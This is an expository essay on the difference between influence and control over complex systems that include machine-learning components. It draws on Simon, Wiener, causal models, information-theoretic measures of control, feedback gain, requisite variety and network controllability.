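# Influence and control in complex systems that include AI

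## Complex systems, operators and machine-learning components

A complex system is a system of many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to infer from the parts and their rules. Markets, cities, ecosystems and the human body are common examples. People who act on such systems often change the outcome without being able to choose it. For example, a central bank that raises interest rates will affect prices, but it cannot pick next year's inflation rate. Engineers and management scholars have worked on this gap between affecting an outcome and choosing it since at least the 1940s. The problem now involves artificial intelligence too, because machine-learning models make or shape decisions inside many technical and social systems. A system that includes such models is an AI-integrated system.

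### What makes a system complex

The usual starting point for describing complex systems is Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon declined to define the term formally, but he roughly meant a system with "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". He considered the whole to be more than the sum of its parts in the practical sense that someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction still cannot easily work out the properties of the whole. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, build their account of AI on the same passage.

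On this reading, complexity depends partly on the observer, since what is hard to infer with pencil and paper may be easy with a computer. Other accounts make a stronger claim. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) concedes that the field has no standard definition, but holds that analysis of the components cannot yield the new properties of the whole. The difference seldom matters to people who have to act, because a deduction that is possible but takes too long can't help them decide.

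A mechanical clock is complicated but not complex. It has many parts and takes skill to repair, but each wheel does one job, and a clockmaker who studies the wheels one at a time can predict how the hands will move and what a broken tooth will do. (Usage varies. Xu and colleagues call the clock "simple", and Simon treated thousand-part watches as complex.) In a market, by contrast, the parts respond to one another. *Uncertain Times* (American Scientist, 2020) gives the example of traders who see prices falling, follow the herd and sell, and so cause the drop they fear. A study of one trader alone would miss this, because what the trader does depends on what everyone else is doing. *What Makes a System Complex?* (Cotsaftis, 2007) adds that a system that has become complex filters action from outside, which makes it sturdier against shocks and presumably also less responsive to well-intended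 intervention.

The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that describe its condition at one moment. The state of a bath, for example, is the level and temperature of its water. An economy also has a state, but nobody can write down all the quantities that make it up.

*Feedback* is the return of a system's output as an input. It can damp a change, as when a thermostat turns on the heating in a room that has cooled. It can also amplify a change, as when shoppers notice that toilet paper is running short and worsen the shortage by buying more. *Delay* is the time between a cause and its effect, and it makes feedback hard to use. For example, a person who turns up a cold shower, feels no change, and turns the tap again will soon be scalded. Most complex systems contain many damping and amplifying loops. According to *How can we think the complex?*, variable delays among those loops make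 prediction impossible in principle, since nobody can know whether an effect will die down before it has had time to grow. That claim is too strong for systems with measured delays, though it describes most markets well enough.

*Coupling* is the degree to which a change in one part quickly and unavoidably changes another. Simon explained it with an office building. Its outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, temperatures within each room even out within hours, while differences between rooms take days to even out. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of difference between them. The rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small (below some bound $\varepsilon$) for neighbours on either side of a room wall,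 and zero for cubicles that share no wall. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends only on their aggregate behaviour in the long run.

Herbert Simon thought economies were roughly made up of parts that are only weakly linked to each other. The price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other prices and some broad aggregates, although consumption has strong links to nearly everything. A system can therefore be complex without everything in it strongly affecting everything else. An operator who works within one part and looks only a short way ahead may do rather well, but problems arise where that part is strongly linked to others.

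Traffic illustrates the last two terms, nonlinearity and emergence. *Nonlinearity* means that effects are not proportional to their causes. Fifty extra cars make no difference to an empty motorway but may bring a nearly full one to a standstill. *Emergence* is the appearance of behaviour in the whole system that no part shows by itself. An example is the "phantom" traffic jam, which forms and clears with no accident or roadworks to explain it. Xu and colleagues attribute these jams to waves of stopping and starting that pass back through the traffic, and inspecting a single car would not reveal these waves.

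### Trained models and the people who steer them

In an ordinary program a person writes the rules. A programmer at a bank might write that the system refuses any loan above five times the applicant's income, and anyone who dislikes the result can find that line and change it. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training. The developer writes a general formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and chooses a measure of error or success. A training procedure then runs the formula on examples, measures how far the output falls short, shifts the numbers slightly in whatever direction reduces the shortfall, and repeats this a very large number of times. The product is a huge table of numbers. No line in it contains the rule about loans, and a developer who wants different behaviour usually has to change the examples, the measure or the procedure,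 train again, and look at what comes out. An early case is the checkers program that Arthur Samuel of IBM described in 1959. He gave the program the rules, some indication of which way progress lay, and a list of factors that might matter, with gaps and overlaps in it. He did not tell it how much each factor counted or even whether it was good or bad. After 8 or 10 hours of machine play, Samuel reported, a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. (The program never lived up to the billing it received, as the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* notes, but the method did.)

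An operator is whoever tries to steer a system, and an intervention is a change the operator makes to one part to change another. Who counts as an operator depends on which part of the system one considers, as in a city where most drivers follow routes that a trained model suggests on their phones.

An operator in a traffic control room uses cameras and sensor readings to decide when to retime the lights, close a lane or put a warning on a sign. A pilot with an autopilot is in much the same position, as is a clerk who accepts or rejects a model's recommendation on a benefits claim. These people act within seconds or minutes. They can follow, correct, override or switch off the automated system if they have been given the means, but they cannot change how the model works.

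The company that trained the routing model can change how it behaves. *Out of Control* (2025), a paper that applies control engineering to AI, sorts the available measures by layer. At the bottom, a developer can manage the computing hardware and its workload. Further up, it can change the model's design, the flow of training data, and settings such as the learning rate, which fixes how large each adjustment in training is. Near the top, it can use reward modelling (training a second model to score outputs), directly change internal circuits that researchers understand, and add filters that block harmful output. Most of these measures act on the conditions under which behaviour forms, and only a few, such as the filters, act on the behaviour itself. The developer also has a wider reach than the controller, because one new version of the model alters the routes of every driver who uses it.

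A regulator acts less directly still. It uses reporting duties, required tests, limits on use, fines and bans to influence companies, which then act on the model, which acts on the drivers. According to Kolt and colleagues, the regulator's main handicap is a lack of information. By the time anyone properly understands what an AI system can do and how it is affecting the world, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare this with border closures in a pandemic, which work best early, when the evidence for them is weakest. A regulator's interventions can also be short-lived. The United States government issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and a new president revoked it in January 2025.

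All of these operators are part of the system. When the controller closes a lane, drivers move, their phones record the movement, and the company may later train its model on those records. A rule from the regulator changes what the company builds, which changes the conditions the controller has to manage.

### Wiener's problem

The modern worry about control comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. During the Second World War he worked on a new kind of anti-aircraft cannon, and according to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, this work led him and his colleagues to develop a science of feedback systems. In *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener described this science, cybernetics, as the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. Control in this tradition means using information about results to keep a system on course towards a goal.

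In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the printed version of a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959, Wiener (1960) disputed the assumption that a machine can produce only what people put into it, so that people can always step in and change its course. One reason was that machines work faster than people, and a person may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, like a driver who sees a wall too late to avoid it. Another was that some machines learn. He cited checkers programs that reviewed their past games, changed the weight they gave to each factor, and after 10 to 20 hours beat their programmers with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

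Wiener's most useful point for the study of control is that people who are able to change a machine's course may still fail to avoid a disaster because they don't know enough to act. He compared their position to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient falls over because they can no longer sense the position of their body. His industrial example was a bottle factory with a program that maximises output. The owner can stop the line at any time, but goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles because he learns six months late that he should have. Wiener concluded that where people cannot interfere in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

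He saw the same difficulty in the opposite case, where the person is quick and the process is slow, as in political history or the development of science. The regulator's position is closer to this case than the controller's is.

Samuel disagreed in the same journal that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He may well have been right about the will, but Wiener's argument required only a fast machine and a learning procedure whose results the programmer could not work out beforehand. Samuel had built such a procedure himself. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's late warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified",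 given how much good computers had done. That judgement is hard to fault on the record up to 1981, but the record is little evidence about learning machines in positions of consequence, because there were hardly any.

Later writers extended the worry to AI. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on this history, traces present-day fears of human extinction back to Wiener and to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who expected machine intelligence to quickly surpass the human level. The essay criticizes much of this tradition for always taking the designer's point of view, never that of a user who barely understands her laptop, and for tending towards elaborate speculation about all-powerful adversaries. It draws a bleaker possibility from the political theorist Langdon Winner, that people may become so dependent on a technology that they end up working to maintain it, even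 though no machine has outwitted them.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give some support to this wider view in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They observe that most writing on the topic uses "loss of control" to mean a failure to constrain an AI system. They tie control to people's ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and conclude that people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence, simply because the AI disrupts what they were trying to do.

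### The argument in outline

The following sections test, step by step, an argument that starts from Wiener's patient. A person can have influence, the power to change what a system does, and still be unable to get the result they want. Control also requires effective interventions, meaning ones that change the outcome enough, and the knowledge to choose the right one in time. Operators of complex systems often lack both. Damping feedback can cancel most of an intervention's effect, while amplifying feedback, delay and nonlinearity can produce effects nobody intended.

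Machine-learning components may make things worse. Training produces behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed. Kolt and colleagues point out that a large model's average error falls predictably as developers add data and computing power, but that it is hard to predict which abilities the model will acquire. Models also act quickly, and their outputs change the human behaviour that supplies their next round of training data. If each step in this argument holds, human influence over AI-integrated systems may be weak and its effects unpredictable.

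Every step is open to doubt. Xu and colleagues regard prediction as the link between explaining a system and intervening in it, and expect interventions to fail where the underlying theory predicts badly. American Scientist's essay argues, in effect, that people can have security and a decent life in a world they cannot forecast. Operators of complex systems do sometimes learn enough to act well. Traffic researchers found that a new road can slow down a whole network (Braess's paradox), worked out why, and can now identify which roads to close. Machine learning might help with such discoveries as easily as it hinders them. Claims that an intervention is "weak" and that it is "unpredictable" also need separate evidence, because its effect may be small but predictable, or large and unexpected.

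## Influence and control defined

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, reportedly holds that an actor in a complex system controls almost nothing but influences almost everything, though the attribution is second-hand. dbremen's *Complexity*, a page of personal study notes, opens with the same sentence but has "everything" in place of "almost everything". The notes never name Page but cover much the same ground as his recorded lectures. The blurb for the last of those lectures, in TheTVDB's *All Seasons*, says a little more mildly that people can't control complex systems but may be able to harness them.

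On The Inequality Podcast (2025), Page described a dog chasing a rabbit around his backyard. If the rabbit moved only once in a while, one could treat the chase as a series of resting points, which is how economists usually study the effect of a policy. That approach stops working when the rabbit moves as often as the dog and reacts to it. The dog then influences nearly every turn the rabbit takes without choosing any of them. Page added that a complex system does not return to where it was after being disturbed, unlike a ball pushed up the side of a basin. If he is right, even small pushes may leave lasting differences.

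The remark's claim about influence is weaker than its claim about control. (The political scientist Brian Klaas drops both of the "almosts" in Big Think's *We control nothing, but we influence everything*.) Cook, in *The original butterfly effect*, objects that a butterfly's wingbeat usually has no effect, even in a chaotic system, where tiny differences can grow into large ones. Such systems are sensitive in particular ways under particular circumstances, and at other times even a raging bull may make little long-term difference. Cook also sees an advantage in this, since a system that is hard to control is also hard to tamper with. Whether someone has influence therefore has to be settled case by case, using a definition that allows for a person having none.

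### What an intervention would change

An operator has influence over an outcome if some available intervention would change the outcome or its probability. This definition follows the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in detail in 2003. On this account, smoking causes cancer if intervening to change how much people smoke would change how many of them get cancer.

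Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, show how this works in a small model of a forest fire. Let $L$ be 1 if lightning strikes, $M$ be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and $F$ be 1 if the forest burns. If either source is enough to start a fire, then

$$F = \max(L, M).$$

If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, then

$$F = \min(L, M).$$

Now suppose a ranger stops the arsonist. In the model, this means replacing the equation for $M$ with $M = 0$ and leaving the other equations unchanged. In the wet forest there is no fire. In the dry forest there is a fire exactly when lightning strikes, so stopping the arsonist makes no difference if it does. The ranger's influence therefore depends on the weather, which the ranger cannot control.

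The crossing-out separates influence from correlation. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, give the example of a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who also ask for it more often because they are more afraid of infection. Simply comparing the vaccinated with the unvaccinated would mix up the effect of the vaccine with the effect of age. Handing out the same number of doses at random would break the link between age and vaccination, so the remaining difference would be due to the vaccine.

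Woodward also distinguished better and worse causal relations, and two of his notions matter a great deal to operators. A relation is *stable* to the extent that it still holds when background conditions change. The link between the match and the fire isn't very stable because it depends on lightning and damp. A relation is *specific* to the extent that different settings of the cause produce different states of the effect. The volume knob on a radio is highly specific because each position gives a different loudness, while the power switch only turns the sound on or off.

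Influence requires very little reliability and very few settings. A lever that works once, in one set of circumstances, still gives its operator influence on that occasion. Control requires more of both, because an operator can't rely on a lever that worked yesterday but may not work today, or use a lever with two settings to choose among eight outcomes.

### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues link control to setting goals and reliably achieving them. They add that the goals must be plausibly attainable but not already certain to come about. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states, any of which would satisfy them.

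The qualifications rule out some odd cases. Nobody controls whether they travel faster than light, because it is physically impossible. An honest lottery player can win but doesn't control the outcome, because they can't win reliably. The sun rises every morning, but people don't control that, because it would rise whatever they did.

Chin and colleagues let the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context and on who sets the goal. For example, an engineer might require equipment to work within its limits 95% of the time. This flexibility is probably unavoidable in a definition meant to cover both school teachers and nuclear power plants, but it lets an operator claim control by choosing an easier goal or a laxer standard. A claim of control is therefore hard to assess unless both the goal and the standard are stated.

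The definition is about getting results, and commanding things is only a means to them. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he can't cook. The definition also makes control relative to a person or group and to a level. The managers of a national food network that delivers meals reliably may have a good deal of control over supply, while a shopper in the same country can do nothing about an empty shelf. *A Delusion of Control*, an article on dependence on global networks, similarly argues that the more people rely on these networks for food, transport and health care, the more individual autonomy they give up.

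According to Chin and colleagues, being in control requires four things, which can be illustrated by a hospital whose managers want to shorten waiting times.

1. **Goal-setting.** The managers must be able to set goals and to reset them. A target that made sense in spring may be hopeless in a winter epidemic, and managers who can't revise it, or who give up on waiting times altogether after missing it once, have lost part of their control.
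2. **A working control loop.** They must sense what is happening, decide what to do, and act, over and over until they reach the goal. Any of these can fail. The figures may arrive two months late, the committee may be unable to agree, or the extra nurses may turn up after the rush is over.
3. **Requisite variety.** They need enough different responses to meet the disturbances they face, an idea that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby turned into a theorem. A hospital that can only open extra beds has no answer to a shortage of anaesthetists. Speed and reach count as well as resources, since a response that takes too long is no response.
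4. **Goal alignment.** The parts of the hospital must pull in roughly the same direction. An emergency department that meets its own target by moving patients into corridors is out of line with the hospital's goal (vertical misalignment) and probably with the goals of the wards that receive them (horizontal misalignment).

The managers can use the list to decide where to look when waiting times don't fall, but not to measure how much control they have. For that, they need a standard of perfect control to compare their own against.

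### Perfect control

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define perfect control for a system in a known starting state and an operator with a set of possible actions. Control is perfect if each action leads to one outcome with certainty and the operator can bring about every possible outcome by choosing the right action.

To measure how far a real system falls short, they use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If an outcome $Y$ takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$, its entropy is

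$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty, a choice among eight equally likely outcomes carries three, and a certainty carries none. Let $X$ be the setting of the operator's lever. Then $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains after the operator has set the lever. This is the *residual uncertainty*, which Touchette and Lloyd also describe as a loss of control. The influence of the lever is whatever uncertainty it removes:

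$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

This quantity is the *mutual information* between lever and outcome. Janzing and colleagues use it as their measure of causal influence in the simple case where one thing affects another and nothing else affects both.

An operator can therefore fail in two ways. *Causal weakness* means that the available interventions change the outcome only slightly, so some or all outcomes are out of the operator's reach. *Unpredictability* means that a lot of uncertainty remains after the operator has acted. The sunrise is a pure case of causal weakness, because it is predictable but nobody can change it. An operator who tries to control somebody else's coin toss with a disconnected lever faces both problems.

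Bringing about an outcome takes more than giving it some chance of happening. Someone who buys a lottery ticket makes a win possible, but we would not say that they can bring one about.

### Four levers

Small examples show how influence and control can differ. Each lever in these examples has two settings, 0 and 1, and the operator uses each half the time.

| Lever | Uncertainty before | Influence | Residual uncertainty | Control |
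|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome copies the lever | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | Full |
| Lever moves a probability from 0.45 to 0.55 | 1 bit | 0.007 bit | 0.993 bit | Almost none over a single case |
| Lever picks one half of eight outcomes | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | Full, if the goal is only a half |
| Hidden coin may reverse the lever, coin unseen | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | None |
| The same lever, coin seen | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | Full |

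The copying lever is an ordinary light switch. The outcome is open until the operator acts, and settled afterwards.

The weak lever raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.45 to 0.55. Over both settings together the outcome is as uncertain as a fair coin, which makes one bit. With the lever at either setting the uncertainty is

$$-0.45\log_2 0.45 - 0.55\log_2 0.55 \approx 0.993 \text{ bit},$$

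so the lever removes only about 0.007 bit. That tiny number can mislead, however. Doctors would be delighted with a drug that raised survival from 45% to 55%. The drug gives them almost no control over whether a particular patient lives, but if they give it to 10,000 patients whose fates don't depend on one another, they can expect about 5,500 survivors instead of 4,500, with chance variation of around 50 either way. If the goal is that more than half should survive, they can achieve it practically every time. A lever can be useless in the single case and dependable in the aggregate. This escape is less open to operators of complex systems, where one case tends to affect the next.

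Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes, and a lever decides whether the result is among the first four or the last four. The lever removes one of the three bits of uncertainty. How much control this gives depends on the goal. Someone who wants a result in the first half can always get it, but someone who wants outcome number three can only raise its chance from one in eight to one in four. Touchette and Lloyd make a similar allowance for continuous quantities such as temperature, which can't be set to an exact value. They count control as perfect to a given accuracy if, for every target, some action always brings the system within that distance of it. A heating system that can't hold a room at exactly 20 degrees may still hold it within half a degree, which is accurate enough for most people.

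The reversing lever is the most instructive. An example is a light in a closed attic with one switch downstairs and another upstairs, wired so that flipping either one changes the light. A person downstairs who can't see the bulb or the other switch knows that flipping the switch will change the light, but not whether it will go on or off. If the upstairs switch is equally likely to be in either position, the light is on half the time whichever way the downstairs switch points. A researcher who recorded only the downstairs switch and the bulb would find no relation between them.

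Janzing and colleagues use this structure to criticise the usual measures of causal strength. The *average causal effect* is the difference that moving the lever makes to the probability of the outcome. Here it is zero, even though the downstairs switch completely determines the light for each position of the upstairs switch. Janzing and colleagues conclude that a sound measure must count this as influence, and the measure they propose gives one full bit. Both values are informative for an operator, because the bit measures how much the switch affects the light and the zero measures how much the person downstairs can do with the switch without seeing the other one. Of the levers discussed, this one best fits Page's remark.

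Touchette and Lloyd work through an equivalent case, in which a controller can either keep a bit as it is or flip it. A controller that reads the bit first can always set it to 0, but one that acts without reading it can't reduce the uncertainty about its value at all. Looking first helps only if the relevant information is available before acting. It won't help the person downstairs if someone upstairs flips the other switch afterward. Some actions also work without looking. A hand brake stops a car whatever its speed, because it sends many different starting states to the same end state.

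More generally, Touchette and Lloyd show that any randomness in how a system responds can be treated as the effect of a hidden variable. An operator who knew the starting state, the action and the hidden variable could predict the outcome with certainty. The residual uncertainty therefore cannot exceed the uncertainty in that variable. It also depends on what the operator can observe, so an operator who learns to observe part of the hidden variable may gain control without changing the lever.

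These figures all assume that the operator uses both settings equally often. If someone leaves the copying lever at 0 for 99 days out of 100, the outcome hardly ever varies, and the mutual information falls from 1 bit to about 0.08. Janzing and colleagues call this lower figure factual influence. They call the highest value that any pattern of use could produce potential influence. They prefer the factual measure, partly because the effects of rarely used settings are hard to estimate from sparse data. For questions of control, the potential measure seems better. An emergency stop button that nobody has pressed in ten years has had no factual influence on the machine, but it is still the most important control on the panel. Its potential influence is still hard to estimate, because nobody can be quite sure that the button works.

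### Prediction, authority and responsibility

Astronomers can predict eclipses to the second and can't do anything about them. Prediction without control is common on Earth too. Page told The Inequality Podcast that half a semester of statistics would be enough to predict the world's output of almost any commodity pretty well over a hundred years, although its price is a different matter. No single producer decides the total. (His example also counts against American Scientist's claim that in complex systems the last thing that happened is almost never informative about what comes next. For quantities such as output, it often is.)

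Control is also possible without much prediction. *Control is key in managing a CAS*, a post on complex adaptive systems by the consultancy The Cynefin Company, goes through the dictionary senses of "control" and observes that none of them mentions prediction. A thermostat shows that this holds in practice as well as in definitions. It keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather or who will leave a window open, though its designer did need to know that turning on the heating makes the room warmer. Control depends on this sort of conditional knowledge, of what would happen if the operator took a given action, and an operator can have it without being able to forecast what will actually happen.

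In some fields "control" mainly means authority. Chin and colleagues quote a military definition of control as the authority that a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. Authority in this sense is a right to give orders, whether or not they produce the intended result. A commander whose radio has failed keeps this authority in full but can't get anything done with it. The distinction matters in organisations, where an official who is "in control" of a process on paper may have no way to affect it.

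Responsibility differs from both influence and control. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot, dry weather. The next-door neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and they die. They would have lived if the neighbour had watered them, so the neighbour had influence over the outcome and, given a hose, control over it as well. Yet several philosophers hold that the weather, not the neighbour's negligence, caused the flowers to die. Halpern and Hitchcock propose ranking possible situations by how normal they are and treating causation as a matter of degree. People who disagree about what is normal, such as whether the neighbour had promised to help, can then agree on what would have happened in each situation and still disagree about the cause.

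Another of their cases shows that someone can cause an outcome without having influence over it. Paula poisons Victoria's tea, but before the poison works, Sharon shoots Victoria dead. Sharon's shot killed Victoria, but stopping Sharon would not have saved her. Similarly, an operator who took the last step before an accident may have caused it and still have had no way to prevent it. Working out who caused a failure, and who should answer for it, does not show who could have prevented it.

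### Can outsiders control a social system at all?

Some social theorists would reject this vocabulary for societies. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss at length, build on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. They regard social systems as self-reproducing, meaning that each system continues itself through its own operations and responds to the outside world only in its own terms. A court, for example, can't take in a politician's wishes directly. It can only process a statute or a filing, and the result depends on legal rules. Watson and Brezovec conclude that outsiders can "perturb" a system but never instruct or command it. In their view, political systems resemble turbulent ecologies more than machines, and control is a fantasy that is now collapsing. They recommend "attunement" instead, which means observing how a system works, shaping its conditions, and intervening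 in ways that its own logic can sustain.

Chin and colleagues accept much of this as a criticism of rigid management, but they reply that attunement closely resembles control. On their definition, a person who understands how a system observes and reacts, and whose interventions reliably lead to the results they want, has control, even if imperfect. The definition already includes indirect methods, such as setting constraints and incentives for people who have their own goals. Chin and colleagues see the dispute as largely one of framing, since Watson and Brezovec stress the limits on outsiders while they themselves stress what outsiders can still do. Their main objection is that treating every intervention as merely a perturbation leaves no way to describe the difference between a system that people can steer and one that they can't, or what is lost when people become unable to steer a system.

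The reply is persuasive on the definition, but it doesn't settle how much control anyone has. If Watson and Brezovec are right that a social system's internal state determines what an outside push will do, the outsider is like the person downstairs, whose switch may do the opposite of what they intend. Whether that person can find out enough about the upstairs switch is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between systems. To judge whether a central bank controls inflation, for instance, one would have to compare how often inflation ended up inside the target range with how often it would have done so if the bank had done nothing.

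## Why an intervention may have little effect

An intervention can change its target exactly as the operator intended and still barely affect the outcome. Often another part of the system offsets the change. Operators also run out of responses, or their one strong intervention changes many things together when the goal requires changing them separately. When one actor stops doing something, another may start doing it.

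### Compensating feedback

Suppose someone puts an electric heater in a room where a thermostat controls the boiler. The heater warms the air, the thermostat turns the boiler down, and the room ends up only slightly warmer than before. The heater works, but the boiler now supplies less heat, which offsets most of the heater's effect.

How much of the effect survives depends on how strongly the system corrects itself. Let $d$ be the change that a push would cause if nothing else responded, and let $x$ be the change that remains once the system has settled. If each unit of remaining change triggers a correction of $K$ units in the opposite direction, then

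$$x = d - Kx, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{d}{1+K}.$$

Engineers call $K$ the *gain*. With $K = 9$, a heater that would have warmed the room by 10 degrees warms it by only 1 degree, because a rise of 1 degree triggers a correction of 9. The correction can't completely cancel the heater's effect in this model, because there would be no correction if the temperature didn't rise.

The formula assumes that the correction stays proportional to the change, but real corrections have a limit. If the boiler was supplying only 9 degrees' worth of heat, it is off once the heater supplies 10, and any further heat warms the room by its full amount. A heater worth 12 degrees then warms the room by 3 degrees, three times as much as the heater worth 10. Predictions based on the room's response to small heaters would badly underestimate the effect of the large one.

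Some systems eventually cancel the effect of a constant push entirely. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated one such system, a controller that keeps adjusting its output for as long as any error remains. When the disturbance varied at random for 1,000 simulated seconds, its correlation with the controlled variable was only 0.043, which he treats as indistinguishable from zero, even though the disturbance acted directly on that variable. The controller's output also acted directly on the variable, and their correlation was 0.002. The disturbance and the output had no direct connection, but their correlation was −0.999 because the output fell whenever the disturbance rose.

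The disturbance varied about 23 times as much as the controlled variable did, and without the controller all of that variation would have reached the controlled variable. An analyst who had only these records would probably conclude that the disturbance didn't matter, which is about right while the controller is running but not without it.

The correction that cancels part of a push also has effects elsewhere. In Kennaway's example, a candle near a thermostat cools the rest of the room because the thermostat responds to the candle's heat as it would to warm weather. In the proportional model, the correction is $K$ times as large as the change that remains. With $K = 9$, an operator who watches only the target sees one unit of change but not the nine units of correction.

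Kennaway concludes that anyone who tries to set a controlled variable directly must either overpower the controller or become another disturbance for it to cancel. When a push should move something through an obvious mechanism but doesn't, his test is to look for another quantity that varies in just the way needed to cancel the push. A null result, such as one from an experiment that changes people's social media feeds, doesn't by itself show whether the intervention has no influence on the outcome or something else is cancelling that influence.

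### Policy resistance

In societies, the correction usually comes from people pursuing their own ends, and nobody has designed it. Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded the modelling method system dynamics, gave a well-known example in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971). In his simulated city, a low-cost housing programme attracted more people who needed work and took up land that employers could have used, so it worsened the job shortage for the people it was supposed to help. Writers on system dynamics call this kind of outcome *policy resistance*.

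Forrester's result came from a simulation built on his own assumptions. It shows how a city's response could make a housing policy fail, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens. As with the heater in the room, the size of the gain matters. With a gain of 0.5, a policy keeps two thirds of its effect, which would be enough for most governments. The objection that the system will compensate is therefore weak without an estimate of how much.

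An intervention's effect is hard to estimate because the responses that offset it take different amounts of time. A thermostat responds in minutes, but families take years to move and firms take years to build. A policy can look successful for its first few years, before these slower responses offset it, and an early evaluation will then overstate its lasting effect.

### Too few responses

Even where nothing pushes back, an operator may not have enough different responses. Ashby's law of requisite variety measures this shortage by counting, and *variety* here simply means the number of distinct possibilities. Suppose that $V_D$ different disturbances can occur and the operator has $V_R$ responses. Suppose also that two different disturbances, met with the same response, always lead to different outcomes. Then the number of outcomes that remain possible, $V_O$, satisfies

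$$V_O \geq \frac{V_D}{V_R}.$$

Suppose a power grid's control room has 8 emergency procedures for 64 possible faults. At least one procedure must cover 8 or more faults, and different faults handled by the same procedure lead to different end states. There will therefore be at least 8 end states, however the engineers assign procedures to faults. To reach the same end state every time, they would need 64 procedures.

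Eight procedures can reduce 64 faults to the minimum of eight end states if the procedures suit the faults. Suppose the faults are numbered from 0 to 63, the procedures from 0 to 7, and procedure $r$ turns fault $d$ into end state $d - 8r$. If an engineer always picks the largest $r$ that keeps the end state from being negative, the end state will be between 0 and 7. If the faults are equally likely, they carry six bits of uncertainty. The choice of procedure can remove at most three, so at least three remain.

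The result depends mostly on the assumption about outcomes. A grid with plenty of spare capacity may end in the same healthy state after many different faults, and its engineers then need far fewer procedures than the formula gives. Extra time also helps. Engineers who can apply two procedures in a row have up to 64 ordered pairs to choose from, if there is time to apply both before the fault takes effect and each pair has a different effect. But the calculation assumes that the engineers always identify the fault correctly, so in practice they may do worse than eight.

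The law also covers only the number of possible outcomes, not how good or bad they are. The engineers have enough control if all eight end states keep the lights on, but if one is a blackout, the law can't be used to work out how often it will happen. Operators can therefore get by with few responses if they can prevent some disturbances, build in spare capacity, or settle for a broad goal. Doing one of these is usually easier than inventing 56 more procedures.

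### A hub with ten leaves

An operator may also have one powerful lever that affects many parts of a system but cannot move them independently. Suppose a head office sends the same instructions to ten branches, which do not communicate with each other. In network terms, the head office is a hub and the branches are leaves. An outsider would need more than one separate input to put all eleven offices into any chosen combination of states, because instructions sent through the head office reach every branch in the same form.

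Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, answered this question for networks in general. They used a linear model, in which each node's rate of change is a weighted sum of the states of the nodes that point to it, plus any outside input. They counted a network as controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. If $h(t)$ is the state of the hub and $a_i$ is the strength of its link to leaf $i$, the leaf follows

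$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i\,h(t).$$

Over any period, leaf $i$ changes by $a_i$ times the accumulated signal from the hub. If $a_1$ is twice $a_2$, the first leaf always changes twice as much as the second, whatever the hub does. The hub influences every leaf but is far from fully controlling them, because it cannot produce most combinations of leaf states. To choose all the states freely, the outsider needs ten separate inputs for the eleven nodes, one to each of nine leaves and one to the hub, which controls the tenth leaf.

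The general rule uses a *matching*, a set of links in which no two share a starting node or an end node. If $N$ is the number of nodes and $|M^*|$ is the number of links in the largest possible matching, the minimum number of inputs is

$$N_D = \max(N - |M^*|,\ 1).$$

All ten links in the example start at the hub, so a matching can contain only one of them, which leaves $11 - 1 = 10$ nodes that need their own input. Liu and colleagues call these *driver nodes*. They applied the rule to 37 real networks, and some results were surprising.

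| Network | Nodes | Share that are driver nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast (larger map) | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Food web, Little Rock | 183 | 54.1% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Mobile phone contacts | 36,595 | 20.4% |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | 16.5% |
| Consulting firm | 46 | 4.3% |
| Manufacturing firm | 77 | 1.3% |

Liu and colleagues found that gene networks are harder to control than networks of people, though one might expect cells to have evolved networks that are easy to control. The difference is mostly due to the number of links per node and how evenly they are spread. The yeast gene network has about three links per gene, while the manufacturing firm's network has about 29 per person. Driver nodes tend not to be hubs. Liu and colleagues infer that a few individuals could in principle control some whole social networks.

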